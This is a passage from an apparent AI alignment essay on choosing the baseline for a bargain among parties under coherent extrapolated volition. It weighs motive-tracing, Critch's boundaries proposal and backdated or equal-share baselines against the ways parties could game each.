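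A party could also support people who have never heard of the bargain, such as a general who wants a neighbouring country's oil or a preacher who sincerely wants converts. These people's motives would pass the test, so the AI would have to trace the money and ask why the party had provided it. Some parties would not even need proxies. A movement that had always wanted to grow would get full credit for growing, while a rival that started recruiting in response would get none.

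A very capable AI might detect much of this, because the detailed model of people that it would need for CEV might also reveal why they had acted. Alexandros suggested that the AI could try to infer whether anyone had deliberately gamed CEV, which he thought would deal with both copying and killing. But he saw no way to separate deliberate extermination from ordinary evolution, and wondered whether the distinction made sense. The motives of organisations are even harder to infer, because hundreds of people may approve a data centre for different reasons.

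### Boundaries instead of motives

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, suggests a way to choose a disagreement point without reading anyone's mind. Critch argues that a fallback is meaningful only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. Two people who fail to agree can each go home, but this is a stable fallback only if neither can follow the other and break down the door. Critch calls these protections boundaries, and they include a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border.

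In Critch's proposal, the disagreement point depends first on whether a strong physical boundary already separates the parties. If there isn't one, it depends on whether a social convention protects a weaker boundary. If there is no such convention, it depends on whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on. Critch's post presents this as a research idea and doesn't work it out for any particular bargain.

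Boundaries often give sensible answers in the earlier cases. A keeps what it invents at home. A's unused weapon doesn't count, because the AI assumes that B can walk away without being attacked. Donors who listen to A and then choose to give it money have let A cross their boundaries.

The theft case is harder. If A has put a strong fence around the 5 units it took, a physical boundary now protects them, and the AI would settle on 15 and 5 without considering what the parties would have agreed to in advance. Parties would then have a reason to seize things and fortify them before launch. To prevent this, the AI would have to use the boundaries as they stood before the theft, which again requires choosing a past date or reconstructing what would otherwise have happened.

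In a comment on the post, Vladimir_Nesov suggested that when a bargain fails, the parties may escalate and bargain again within tighter boundaries, moving closer to open conflict with each failure. Going home would then be only the mildest fallback. A party that expected to do well in later rounds would have less reason to accept a bargain that assumed everyone would stop after the first round.

### Reconstructing what would have happened

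Even if the AI knew exactly who had grabbed what and why, it would still have to work out what the parties would otherwise have held. This is easy if A took 5 units from B last week. But if A took them ten years before launch, and B would have invested them at 7 per cent a year, B would now have almost 10 units more, so returning 5 would restore only about half of its loss. If A invested them better and turned them into 20, the AI would have to decide how much of the extra came from A's skill. It would also have to consider what others would have done, since a third party might have robbed B if A had not.

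Better information doesn't always solve the problem. In Schmidt-Trenz's game, the AI could know both people's resources and every option open to them and still not know how they would have behaved without the prospect of a contract. In two of the four possible balances the parties hold equal amounts, and in the other two one party holds 3 units and the other 2. Depending on which balance the AI chose, the Nash rule would divide the 12 units evenly or give one party 6.5 and the other 5.5. With logarithmic utility and a vast future the difference could be much larger, so each party would have reason to argue that the balance that favored it is the one that would have arisen.

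A designer could make this approach more manageable by combining it with a backdated baseline. The AI would start from what each party held on a past date and credit later gains only if good evidence showed that the party had made them without harming anyone. This resembles the exception that judges make in territorial disputes for the normal continuation of earlier activity. The rule would favour parties with good records and lawyers, and some honest gains would go uncredited. But the AI would have to reconstruct only the gains that somebody claimed, instead of a whole missing history.

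Baselines that ignore holdings, such as equal shares or a random dictator, do not require reconstructing a world in which nobody grabbed. They also stop the bargain from rewarding parties for seizing resources, building them up or preparing threats. A party could still gain by capturing the AI, or by recruiting supporters if the bargain took their number into account.
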